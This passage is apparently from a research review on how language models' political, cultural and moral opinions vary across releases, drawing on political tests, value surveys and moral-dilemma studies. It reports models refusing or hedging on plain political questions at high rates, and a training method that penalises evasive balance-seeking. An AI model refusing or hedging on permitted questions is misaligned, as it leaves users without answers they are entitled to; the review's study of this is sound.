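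The evidence does not show whether Grok's default range changed, because every user in the February conversations gave some hint of their views. In July, Grok 4.3 declined to take a position in 98 per cent of its answers to users who gave no hint. No one asked either release to argue the pro-choice case, so Grok 4.3 might do that well. The evidence shows only that the range of positions Grok gives to users who reveal their views became narrower at the pro-choice end.

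Grok 3 is no longer available, so Timoneda could make the comparison only because the February conversations had been saved. For this reason, Metaxa and Engler (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argue for asking models political questions every day or week.

### Even-handedness and refusal

Developers now try to make their models politically even-handed. OpenAI reports in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that, by its own measure, GPT-5 showed 30 per cent less bias than the company's earlier models. A training method published by the Center for AI Safety illustrates how training for even-handedness can reduce the spread of a model's answers.

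Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, had a judge model rate each answer to one set of prompts from 1 (left-leaning) to 5 (right-leaning). The reward is highest at 3, so a model that gave half its answers at 1 and half at 5 would receive little reward, even though its answers would be balanced on average. The reward therefore favours individually balanced answers over a balanced mix of left- and right-leaning ones. This gives up distributional pluralism but may increase Overton pluralism if the balanced answers set out the competing views.

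Phan and colleagues warn that training a model for balance alone pushes it towards hedging and refusing, because these are easier ways to look balanced. To prevent this, they multiply the reward for balance by a score for helpfulness, so an evasive answer gets little reward however balanced it is. On a separate set of prompts, they reward the model for helpfulness alone, including when it has to take a side.

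The method raised Qwen3-14B's score for treating two sides alike from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent, and its score for helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent. The test used requests to argue for and against paired subjects such as socialism and capitalism. The helpfulness score roughly measures the range of opinion a model can express on request, since a model has to argue the requested side to score well. Training for even-handedness can therefore narrow a model's default answers while making it more likely to argue either side when asked.

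Phan and colleagues scored successive GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models and found no consistent trend in balance or helpfulness. Grok 4.3, for example, scored lower than Grok 4.1 Fast on both balance (25.2 against 47.4 per cent) and helpfulness (71.5 against 87.6 per cent), though the two models belong to different tiers.

Refusal reduces the spread of expressed positions more directly. On abortion, Timoneda found that GPT-5.5 declined to take a position in 7 per cent of its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 in 92 per cent and Gemma 4 in all. These figures include replies that set out both sides without endorsing either. Gemma's first reply was usually a long account of both sides, which could fully satisfy Overton pluralism. When users pressed it, Gemma replied that the question had no objective answer, which does not describe anyone's view. Both replies count as refusals and add no positions to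 an opinion distribution, but only the second represents fewer views.

A model can also refuse often and still express a range of views when it does take a position. DeepSeek V4 Flash declined in 76 per cent of its answers on abortion, but when it took a position, its average ranged from 0.1 for strongly conservative users to 8.2 for liberal ones.

Models can express positions in role-play that they do not express when asked directly. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 political scenarios, such as a workplace union dispute, that increased the pressure to choose a side in stages. Judge models rated how firmly each reply took a position, from 0 to 5. The average was 3.08 for direct political questions and 4.47 in the scenarios. But the firmer answers did not vary more in political direction. Seven of the eight models leaned left on average, and liberal values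 such as egalitarianism scored 16.4 out of 20 across the models, compared with 9.3 for conservative values such as respect for tradition. These models' neutral answers to direct questions seem to have hidden a political leaning more than a wide range of views.

A model that refuses a plain question without describing the debate represents fewer views to the person asking. If it explains the main positions fairly, or will argue any of them on request, users can still get those views, though they have to know to ask. Models can also refuse some users more often than others. Claude took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else.

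### Are the tests reliable enough?

The main objection to this research is that political tests are poor instruments. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, point out that the makers of the Political Compass have published little about how they developed or tested it. Some of its propositions are loaded, and others, such as one about astrology, have no clear link to politics. Faulborn and colleagues gave 11 models the compass's propositions and political items from the established World Values Survey, in 30 prompt versions each. The results often changed with the prompt, and the compass exaggerated the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5.

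The compass test may exaggerate GPT-3.5's lean more than GPT-4's, which weakens the evidence that GPT-4 was closer to the centre. Part of the difference of about one point between them would then come from the test. Using the same test for both releases removes an error only if the error affects both equally.

Faulborn and colleagues propose a better measure of position. For statements on each side of politics, they subtract the share of answers that disagree from the share that agree, and then combine the two results:

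bias = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) / 2

Scores on the test run from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The test also includes a reversed version of every statement, so a model that agrees with everything scores 0 instead of appearing to have an ideology. A model that always gives a neutral answer also scores 0, even though it endorses neither side and the first model endorses both. Even a sounder test of political position therefore cannot replace a measure of the spread of opinion.

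Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found the tests more dependable, at least when the wording stays the same. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, they gave 26 models the Political Compass and two similar tests, and the scores were fairly stable when the tests were repeated. But they also found that the compass's social axis doesn't measure what it is supposed to.

Asking about specific issues avoids some of these problems. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the positions of nine models on 24 political issues under several ways of prompting. The position never changed in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Presenting an opposing argument changed it in 45 cases, but one model's position changed on 14 issues and another's on only one. Some of the apparent instability in tests therefore reflects real differences in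 how easily models' positions change. All nine models leaned the same way on eight of the issues, and an average over all 24 could hide that agreement.

A single score can also hide variety within a model. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* compares 31 models with American voters, legislators and judges. The models' overall lean was small because their extreme views on particular topics offset one another. A newer model with moderate views on every topic could therefore get the same overall score.

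GPT-4 could reach a wider range of positions than GPT-3.5, and this difference is harder to attribute to the test. In the authoritarian-left role, the two models' social scores differed by more than five points, while Debevc and colleagues found that translating the Political Compass test often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

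## Cross-national value surveys

Cross-national surveys show how common a model's answers are among people in dozens of countries, whereas a political test only places the model on a scale. Researchers can use the surveys to see which populations a model's answers resemble, and whether it can answer as an Egyptian as well as it can answer as a Swede. Most studies that use these surveys report only how closely a model's answers match a country's, which does not by itself show how much the model's answers vary.

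### The surveys and the cultural map

The World Values Survey (WVS) is an academic survey of beliefs about religion, family, politics, trust and morality. Researchers have run seven waves of it since 1981. The latest, from 2017 to 2022, has 259 questions and covers 66 countries and territories, with more than 1,000 respondents in each.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of the questions to draw a "cultural map" of the world. These questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, national priorities and the qualities children should learn. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of these answers that vary most from person to person. The first sum runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression"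 values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. The second runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones.

A country's place on the map is the average of its respondents' scores on the two sums. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the map from 393,536 responses to the WVS and its sister survey, the European Values Study. The two sums accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in the ten answers. If the scores have their usual standard deviation of 1 before rescaling, a typical individual lies about 2.4 points from the world average. The map doesn't show this variation among individuals because it plots each country as a single point.

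*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger test, GlobalOpinionQA, with 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the WVS. The researchers compared the probability a model gives to each option with the share of a country's respondents who chose it. The score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between these two distributions, averaged over questions. Unlike the map, this score reflects how divided a country is on each question, but not which groups disagree.

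Durmus and colleagues tested one model, an assistant from Anthropic. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions it was far more certain than any population. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent. Forty-one per cent of people in the United States chose that answer, compared with 49 per cent in Turkey and 83 per cent in Russia.

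### Five GPT versions on the map

Tao and colleagues put the ten map questions to five OpenAI models: GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. They date the models' releases from May 2020 to May 2024. For GPT-3 they used text-davinci-002, a post-trained model that Santurkar and colleagues had also tested, so the series contains no base model.

The first wording of the prompt began "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." Nine variants replaced "average human being" with phrases such as "typical person", "individual" or "world citizen". The researchers set the temperature to 0, asked each question once per wording and averaged the ten positions. They then repeated this for 107 countries and territories, telling the model each time that it was born and lived there. They tested GPT-3 with only the first wording, because OpenAI withdrew the model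 before they could test the rest.

The table gives the average distance between the model and the 107 countries.

| Version | No country named | Country named | Reduction | Countries for which naming helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 12% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 16% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 39% | 78% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 35% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 35% | 71% |

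When the prompt named no country, all five versions were on the self-expression side of the map, among the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 points from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. On the axis from traditional to secular values, the versions moved back and forth without a trend. The average distance from the world's countries rose and then returned almost to where it began, so the default position was no closer to them after four years of releases.

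Naming a country in the prompt helped the three later versions much more than the first two, which suggests that the range of positions they could be prompted to express had become wider or more accurate. The distances do not show which, because a model that moved a long way for every country, but in the wrong direction, would score badly despite having a wide range. Measuring the width would require knowing how far apart the 107 prompted positions are.

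For some countries, GPT-4o's answers matched the population less closely when it was asked to answer as someone from that country than when it was asked to answer as an unspecified "average human being". Its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distance from Switzerland rose from 0.45 to 2.48.

The design does not measure within-model spread. At temperature 0, the model gives its most probable answer each time, and averaging then removes any differences in its answers across the ten wordings. Suppose an older release rates the importance of God at 3 out of 10 under five wordings and 9 under the other five, while its successor gives 6 every time. Both average 6, so they are plotted at the same point. Even without averaging, differences between wordings would measure sensitivity to phrasing rather than within-model spread. Asking a model to be "average" or "typical" also encourages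 it to leave out unusual views.

### A correct average with nobody disagreeing

When GPT-4o answered as a Jordanian, the distance between its position and Jordan's fell from 4.10 to 0.36. This is a large improvement, but the distance would have fallen just as much if the model's answers had reflected none of the disagreement among Jordanians.

In an invented example of how this can happen, people in a country rate how justifiable abortion is from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Half answer 1, 30 per cent answer 5 and 20 per cent answer 10. By default, a model answers 7 half the time and 9 the other half. When told to answer as someone from the country, it always answers 4.

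| | People | Model by default | Model told the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Effective number of answers | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| OpinionQA alignment score | 1 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| GlobalOpinionQA similarity | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On a map of averages, the model now matches the country perfectly, although no one there gave the model's answer. The OpinionQA score also rises, because 4 is nearer to most people's answers than 7 or 9. The GlobalOpinionQA score stays at zero, because the model and the people never choose the same number. Depending on the measure, a researcher could therefore report perfect agreement, a moderate improvement or no improvement, and none of these results would show that the model had stopped varying its answers.

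Durmus and colleagues found a similar error in a real case, when they asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model answered "morally unacceptable" 0.8 per cent of the time by default and 73.9 per cent of the time when asked how someone from Russia would answer. About 31 per cent of Russians gave that answer. More Russians, 42.1 per cent, said "morally acceptable", an answer the model gave only 0.5 per cent of the time when answering for Russia. Across all the questions, the model's answers for Russia were still closest to those of Russians.

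### Later GPT versions, and how the request is worded

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) put 144 World Values Survey questions to eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5. It used the OpinionQA formula to score how closely each model's answers matched survey responses from 66 countries. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment, 0.86, and GPT-3.5 was among the lowest.

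The gain was larger when the researchers told the models which country to represent. With no country named, the alignment of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5 with China was 0.78, 0.82 and 0.83. When the models had to answer as someone from China, it was 0.78, 0.82 and 0.90. For Germany, the figures were 0.80, 0.85 and 0.88 with no country named, and 0.82, 0.87 and 0.91 when the models had to answer as someone from Germany.

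To get these scores, Liu and colleagues showed each model five example distributions and asked it to write down a percentage for every option. The results are good evidence that newer GPT models describe a country's divisions more accurately, but not that the models' own answers are more varied.

The range of opinion a model can be prompted to express also depends on how researchers ask. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four developers' models at a single point in time, using 101 WVS questions. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The prompts named a country as the user's home, as the home of a person the model should play, or as the home of someone whose answer the model should predict. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's average distance from people's answers was 0.34 in the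 first case, 0.31 in the second and 0.27 in the third. Claude's was 0.29 in all three.

Tao and colleagues assigned models roles, while Durmus and colleagues asked them for predictions, so the results are hard to combine into one series. A newer model tested with a prediction prompt could appear to have a wider or more accurate range than an older one tested with a role, simply because the prompts differ.

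Evidence is mixed on whether translating survey questions brings a model's answers closer to those of people who speak the language. Durmus and colleagues found that asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of the language's speakers. Wedgwood and colleagues also found little benefit, but Liu and colleagues found that translation improved alignment in more than 82 per cent of 240 comparisons. Liu and colleagues collected percentages and chose countries where the WVS had used only one language. Wedgwood and colleagues collected single answers and compared them with those of everyone interviewed in the language, across several countries.

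### Repeated answers in the European Social Survey

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) used the European Social Survey instead of the WVS, partly because current models may have memorised WVS questions and results. The survey's eleventh wave, from 2023 and 2024, has 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers took 47 of its questions on values and opinions, or 53 counting alternative wordings separately, and asked each of ten commercial models every question 20 times at default settings.

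The study was not designed to compare releases, but its ten models include three pairs of successive ones. Each model answered the same questions repeatedly, so the study directly measures how much a model's answers vary. The spread narrowed only in the GPT pair, where the share of answers that differed from the model's most common answer fell from 13.4 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 11.1 per cent for GPT-5.5. That share rose from 5.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 6.5 per cent for Opus 4.7, and from 19.1 per cent for DeepSeek V3 to 25.5 per cent for V4.

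The differences within the GPT and Claude pairs are small and may not be meaningful. The researchers ran only one round of questions per model, and their measure treats a switch from 6 to 7 on a ten-point scale the same as a switch from 0 to 10. Refusals also fell from 12 to 5 per cent between the two GPT models and rose from 9 to 21 per cent between the two Claude models, so the figures for the newer Claude model are based on fewer answers.

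For the main analysis, Wightman and colleagues kept only each model's most common answer to a question and measured its distance from each respondent's answer. This discards the variation in a model's answers but keeps the differences between people. On questions that all ten models answered, Opus 4.7 had the highest alignment, 0.75, up from 0.70 for Opus 4.6. The researchers note that Opus 4.7 tends to choose the middle of the scale. A middle answer is never very far from anyone's, so some of the gain may come from greater neutrality.

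Within countries, the models were on average closer to people with more education, higher incomes and less religious belief. The gap in alignment between Protestants and Muslims was 0.05, compared with 0.09 between Sweden and Bulgaria, the countries with the best and worst match. Reweighting the countries to have the same social make-up barely changed the differences between them, so those differences do not simply reflect richer or less religious populations.

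Country alone explained 7 to 28 per cent of the variation in how closely individuals matched a model. Adding 15 social characteristics, such as age, occupation and religion, raised this to between 28 and 43 per cent. More than half of the variation remained unexplained for every model, so people with the same nationality and similar backgrounds still differed greatly in how well a model represented them.

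### What fine-tuning on survey answers does

Tao, Liu and Wightman, each with colleagues, compare model releases to some extent. The next three studies measure the loss of differences more directly, though they were not designed to compare releases.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small open models on World Values Survey (WVS) answers to make them better at representing people from different cultures. The training data came from 20 respondents in each of 14 countries: Nigeria, Morocco, Tunisia, Jordan, Cyprus, Serbia, Russia, Tajikistan, China, Australia, New Zealand, the United States, Bolivia and Uruguay. For the test, the models played 80 respondents per country, described by traits such as region, age, class and education, and answered 31 questions in three wordings.

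Alignment measures how close the model's answer is to that of the real person it is simulating, with partial credit for a near miss. Diversity uses the same comparison to measure how much two simulated people from different countries differ. Both run from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning raised alignment in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, and lowered diversity sharply. The table shows diversity and the average number of options a model used per question.

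| | Diversity before | Diversity after | Options used before | Options used after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| People | 37.9 | | 3.6 | |

The alignment score itself favours uniform answers unless a model can predict individuals' views. In one reported example, 54 per cent of people trusted those of another nationality "somewhat", 27 per cent "not very much" and 15 per cent "not at all", which leaves about 4 per cent for "completely". After fine-tuning, nearly all the models answered "not very much" for everyone. On these shares, that single answer would score 74 out of 100, and always answering "somewhat" would score 79. A model that gave the four answers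 in the same proportions as people did, but could not tell which person held which view, would score only 73.

Testing at temperature 0 may have made the loss look worse than it is. The researchers used that setting for every model, so a model that gave "somewhat" a probability of 55 per cent for one person and 90 per cent for another would answer "somewhat" for both. When Bafna and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on survey answers from Baltimore, the variance of its answers rose. They used a larger model and far more detailed profiles, and did not test it at temperature 0. Together, the two results suggest that fine-tuning on survey answers does not always make a model's answers less varied, and that the effect depends on the model, the profiles and the settings.

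The human diversity figure of 37.9 includes disagreement within countries as well as differences between them. Two people drawn at random from a single country, if its answers were split like the trust answers above, would differ by 27 points on average. A shortfall from 37.9 can therefore reflect too little disagreement within countries as much as too little difference between them.

The study happens to include two versions of Llama of the same size. Before fine-tuning, the newer version had slightly higher diversity (24.5 against 21.6), so this pair gives no evidence of narrowing between releases.

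### One shared answer key

Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, is another way to compare agreement among models with agreement among people. It treats a culture as a shared answer key that members know to different degrees. Researchers correlate every respondent's answers with every other respondent's and calculate how much of the variation the strongest common pattern explains. The share is high if most respondents follow one key and lower if the population contains several groups with different keys.

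Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied this to the WVS in ten countries and 12 subject areas. Five countries were ethnically diverse (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States) and five less so (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands). Ten models, including GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 120B and several versions of Llama and Qwen, answered for each country under six prompts, which gave 60 sets of model answers per country to compare with its people's answers.

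In 18 of the 24 combinations of subject and country group, a single answer key explained more of the variation among models than among people. On corruption, the difference was 23 percentage points in the diverse countries and 12 in the others. The models' key matched the human one on at least 80 per cent of these questions, so the models gave the locally typical answers but agreed on them more than people did. On science and technology, the differences were 20 and 15 points, but the keys matched on fewer than half of the questions, so the models largely agreed with one another on answers that were not typical of the people they represented.

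On ethical values, by contrast, models agreed with one another less than people did. A single answer key explained 10 points less among models than among people in the diverse countries, and 22 points less in the less diverse ones. On happiness and well-being, it explained 31 points less in the less diverse countries. The evidence for uniformity across models therefore depends heavily on the subject, and there is none for ethical values, the subject closest to moral opinion.

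These figures cover differences between models and between prompts, but not variation within a model, because each model answered at temperature 0. The group also mixes capable models with small, old ones such as Phi-3, whose erratic answers could lower the apparent agreement. A small sample has the opposite effect. By a standard approximation, even if answers to ten questions were random, the strongest pattern would account for about 20 per cent of the variation among 60 respondents, but only about 12 per cent among 1,000. Some of the smaller positive differences could therefore come from having far fewer models than people.

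*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta, compared 21 models with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel tips or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of them and chose the best of four replies to each. For most requests, two of the replies stood at opposite ends of one of the cultural map's axes, one was balanced and one was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3. Instead of answering multiple-choice questions, the models wrote their own replies to the same requests, 20 times each, and GPT-4o judged which values these expressed.

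In every country, people's preferences centred on the balanced replies but extended well into all four quarters of the map. In English, the models' replies fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expression quarter, which contained only 41 per cent of people's scores. Part of the spread in people's scores is due to chance, because each participant's score is based on a third as many requests as a model's, but chance would not explain why the models' scores all fall on one side of the human average.

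The researchers also sampled four replies from a model to the same request, the most that developers usually show people when collecting preferences. On average, 15 per cent of these sets contained at least one reply with traditional values, and 30 per cent contained at least one with survival values. Raising the temperature did not reliably increase these figures. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent. The models could express many of the missing values without the prompt naming them, but seldom did so in reply to an ordinary request.

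## Moral dilemmas and moral questionnaires

Value surveys mostly ask about general beliefs. Psychologists also study morality through particular cases, such as a betrayal at work, a car crash or a family quarrel, and researchers have given language models thousands of these cases. The models agree with one another on many of them, including some that divide people. It is much less clear that newer models agree more than older ones did, or that each one's own answers vary less, because most studies report averages.

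### What the tests record

Moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, explains moral disagreement by the weight people give to a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. American liberals stress care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the concerns more equally. In the theory's standard questionnaire, people rate 30 items from 0 to 5. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this questionnaire to models. In a related test, the Moral Foundations Vignettes, people read about specific acts, such as a girl laughing at another student who forgets her lines in a play, and rate how wrong each one is from 0 to 4. In both tests, within-model spread is the variation in a model's ratings of the same item, which is lost when ratings are averaged into a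 single score for a concern such as loyalty.

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Researchers who give it to models usually generate thousands of crash scenarios and ask about each one once. They can see how a model's choices vary between scenarios, but not whether it would choose differently if asked about the same scenario again.

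Other tests use everyday dilemmas, often from Reddit, and ask the model for a verdict or a choice between actions that express different values. A model's choices can look varied overall because it chooses kindness in one dilemma and independence in the next, even if it gives the same answer every time it is asked about a given dilemma.

The human figures also need careful interpretation. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* compares running a model repeatedly to asking one participant the same question many times, rather than to polling many people. One person's answers also vary. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), participants who saw a few dilemmas twice in one session, with the options reordered, repeated their choice 69 per cent of the time.

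### The "correct answer" effect

In the best-known early study, *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) repeated 14 experiments from Many Labs 2, a project that had rerun well-known psychology studies with thousands of people. They replaced the human participants with text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model whose answers to Pew's questions were so concentrated. They ran each experiment about 1,000 times at the default temperature of 1.

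Park and colleagues could not analyse six of the 14 experiments as planned, because the model gave the same answer to a central question in at least 99 per cent of runs. They call this the "correct answer" effect, since the model responded as if a question of taste or morality had one right answer. The table shows four of these questions, two of which concern a company chairman whose decision has a harmful or a helpful side effect.

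| Answer | People | Model | Model, options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five people is permissible | 17% | 0% | under 1% |
| The chairman deserves "a lot of blame" for the harm | 49% | 100% | 94% |
| The chairman deserves "a lot of praise" for the benefit | 1% | over 99% | 4% |
| "I am a conservative" | 23% | over 99% | 0% |

Six of the nine uniform answers stayed the same when the order of the options was reversed, but the answers on praise and political orientation did not. On those two questions, the model nearly always chose whichever option came last. Shuffling the options would have made it look evenly split between liberals and conservatives. The model's moral ratings changed much less than its political label. Even in runs where it chose "strongly liberal", its ratings were closer to those of human conservatives than human liberals.

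Park and colleagues also checked whether the answers were uniform because every run used the same prompt. They asked the model to answer the trolley question as a person with randomly chosen demographic traits, for instance a black 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree. All 982 runs still said that pushing the man was impermissible.

The effect did not extend to every moral question. When asked about diverting a trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, the model called this permissible in 36 per cent of runs and did not in 64 per cent, which gives an effective number of answers of 1.9. The experiments also covered only one model, which has long been retired. They show that a model can give nearly uniform moral answers at an ordinary temperature, but they do not show that its successors do the same.

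Richer persona descriptions seem to change models' answers more than demographic labels do. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness*, one persona raised the average ratings for authority and purity across models, another raised those for loyalty and fairness, and a third lowered most of the ratings. The researchers chose these three for their large effects, so a typical persona would change the ratings less.

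### GPT-3.5 from one dated version to the next

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave the driving dilemmas to 52 models, including several dated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most models faced 10,000 or 50,000 crashes and had to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2" in each.

The results are average marginal component effects. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this measure as the average change in the probability of a choice when one attribute changes and the others stay the same. Suppose one group is crossing the road legally and the other illegally. An effect of 0.7 means roughly that the model spares the law-abiding group 85 per cent of the time and the other group 15 per cent, a difference of 70 points. An effect of 0 means it spares each group half the time, and an effect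 of 1 means it always spares the law-abiding group.

| Preference for sparing | GPT-3.5, March 2023 | GPT-3.5, later versions | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law-abiding over lawbreakers | 0.7 | about 0 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Women over men | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Humans over pets | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Fit over unfit people | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Most of the change came early, since the versions from June 2023 to January 2024 gave similar results. Three of the four preferences became much weaker, but this does not necessarily mean that the later versions gave more varied answers, because models that behave very differently can all have an effect of about zero. A model that chooses at random in every crash has an effect of about zero for obeying the law. So does a model that always spares the larger group and ignores the traffic lights, although its answer to any given crash never varies. A model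 that always picks "Case 1" would also score zero if the researchers randomised which group came first.

The latest versions of GPT-3.5 were probably not choosing at random, because they still favoured pedestrians over passengers, with an effect of 0.6. But their choices depended less on law, sex and species than those of earlier versions.

Even if the answers to a single crash became more varied, that might reflect indifference rather than a wider range of views. A model that picks each group half the time has an effective number of answers of 2, the maximum for a two-way choice, whether it switches between two moral arguments or has no basis for choosing. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking about the same crash many times, offering a "no preference" option and reading the model's reasons. The forced choice between two cases did not let the model give reasons or stay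 neutral.

The human averages are just as ambiguous. An effect of 0.1 in favour of women could mean that 55 per cent of people always save the women and 45 per cent always save the men, or that everyone is almost indifferent. GPT-3.5's move from 0.5 to 0.2 brought it closer to the human average, but does not show whether it came closer to the range of human views.

Strong effects are more informative because they limit how much answers can vary. The GPT-4 versions had effects above 0.9 for sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, compared with about 0.6 for people. At 0.9, a model makes the favoured choice about 95 per cent of the time, so its effective number of answers averages at most about 1.2. At 0.6, the limit is about 1.6. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes models' Moral Machine preferences as exaggerated and almost deterministic.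 That description fits GPT-4 but not the later versions of GPT-3.5, whose preferences were often weaker than people's.

### Other lineages in the driving dilemmas

GPT-4's preferences hardly changed between March 2023 and January 2024, but the move to GPT-4o had mixed effects. The preference for the law-abiding rose from 0.6 to 0.8, while the preference for women fell from 0.4 to the human figure of 0.1 and that for larger groups from above 0.9 to 0.7. A single trend towards firmer answers would not produce this pattern.

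Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers over pedestrians with an effect of −0.7, but a later version favoured pedestrians with an effect of +0.7. Users of either version would have heard mostly one side of the dilemma.

Claude models fell into two groups that tier does not explain. Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured passengers, with an effect of about −0.4, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured pedestrians, with an effect of 0.5. Haiku and Sonnet therefore swapped sides between versions 3 and 3.5. The update did not eliminate the spread between Claude models, but a researcher who followed only Haiku or only Sonnet would have reported a large shift in one direction.

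bin Ahmad and Takemoto sum up each model's distance from people by squaring its nine differences from the human effects, adding them and taking the square root. A model that was off by 0.3 on every attribute would be 0.9 away. Updates did not reliably reduce this distance. It fell from 1.2 to 0.9 between Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but rose from 0.8 to 1.6 between the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. GPT-4 came closest to people, at 0.6 to 0.8, and GPT-4o was slightly further away, at 0.9 to 1.0. Like the cultural map, this distance compares only averages.

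All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study cannot show how more recent releases behave. It is still good evidence that moral preferences can change between versions sold under the same name.

### Further from the average American

Psychologists had already put the vignettes to a representative sample of Americans, so models' answers can be compared with a national human baseline. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 116 of the vignettes to 21 models from six developers. Most models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the American sample did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly.

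For almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the human average. They put less weight on loyalty and authority and more on care, fairness and liberty. Kirgis says the study measures "bias and variance", but the variance is between models and between moral foundations. The human baseline is also an average, so the comparison leaves out how much Americans disagreed about each act.

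One result gives indirect evidence of how much each model's answers vary. Some vignettes describe breaches of social convention that harm nobody, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone. All the models except the Grok and Llama models gave these an average rating of about 0 ("not at all wrong"), the lowest on the scale. An average that low requires nearly all the ratings to be 0. For an average of 0.1, for instance, at least 90 per cent of them would have to be. But some people may not have taken the question seriously, and few would mind if models failed to reproduce their views on rotary phones.

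Kirgis also found that models from the same developer resembled one another and that OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 formed a distinct cluster, so the developers' models had not converged on a single moral outlook. Kirgis calls the findings preliminary, partly because they rest on one human sample and usually only ten replies per question.

Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, found more agreement among models. They gave GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models 1,079 dilemmas, each with six possible actions, one for each moral foundation. All of the models chose care and fairness most often, and rarely chose sanctity or loyalty. But GPT-4o had written the dilemmas and helped select them, and making six options equally appealing is difficult. If the caring options were the most sensible advice, the models' agreement would partly reflect how the options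 were written.

The question format also affected the answers. GPT-4o rarely chose the sanctity option from a list of six, but it agreed with the same kind of action comparatively often when asked about it alone. When a model must choose one action from a list, its answer shows only which value it ranks first, not which others it would also accept. A newer release that always chooses care could therefore look narrow even if it accepts as many of the other actions as its predecessor did.

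*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem with disputes from Reddit. Four models judged the same cases under three procedures, and the verdict was the same under all three for only 35.7 per cent of model-case pairs. Verdicts were least stable in morally ambiguous cases, which matter most for measuring a range of opinion.

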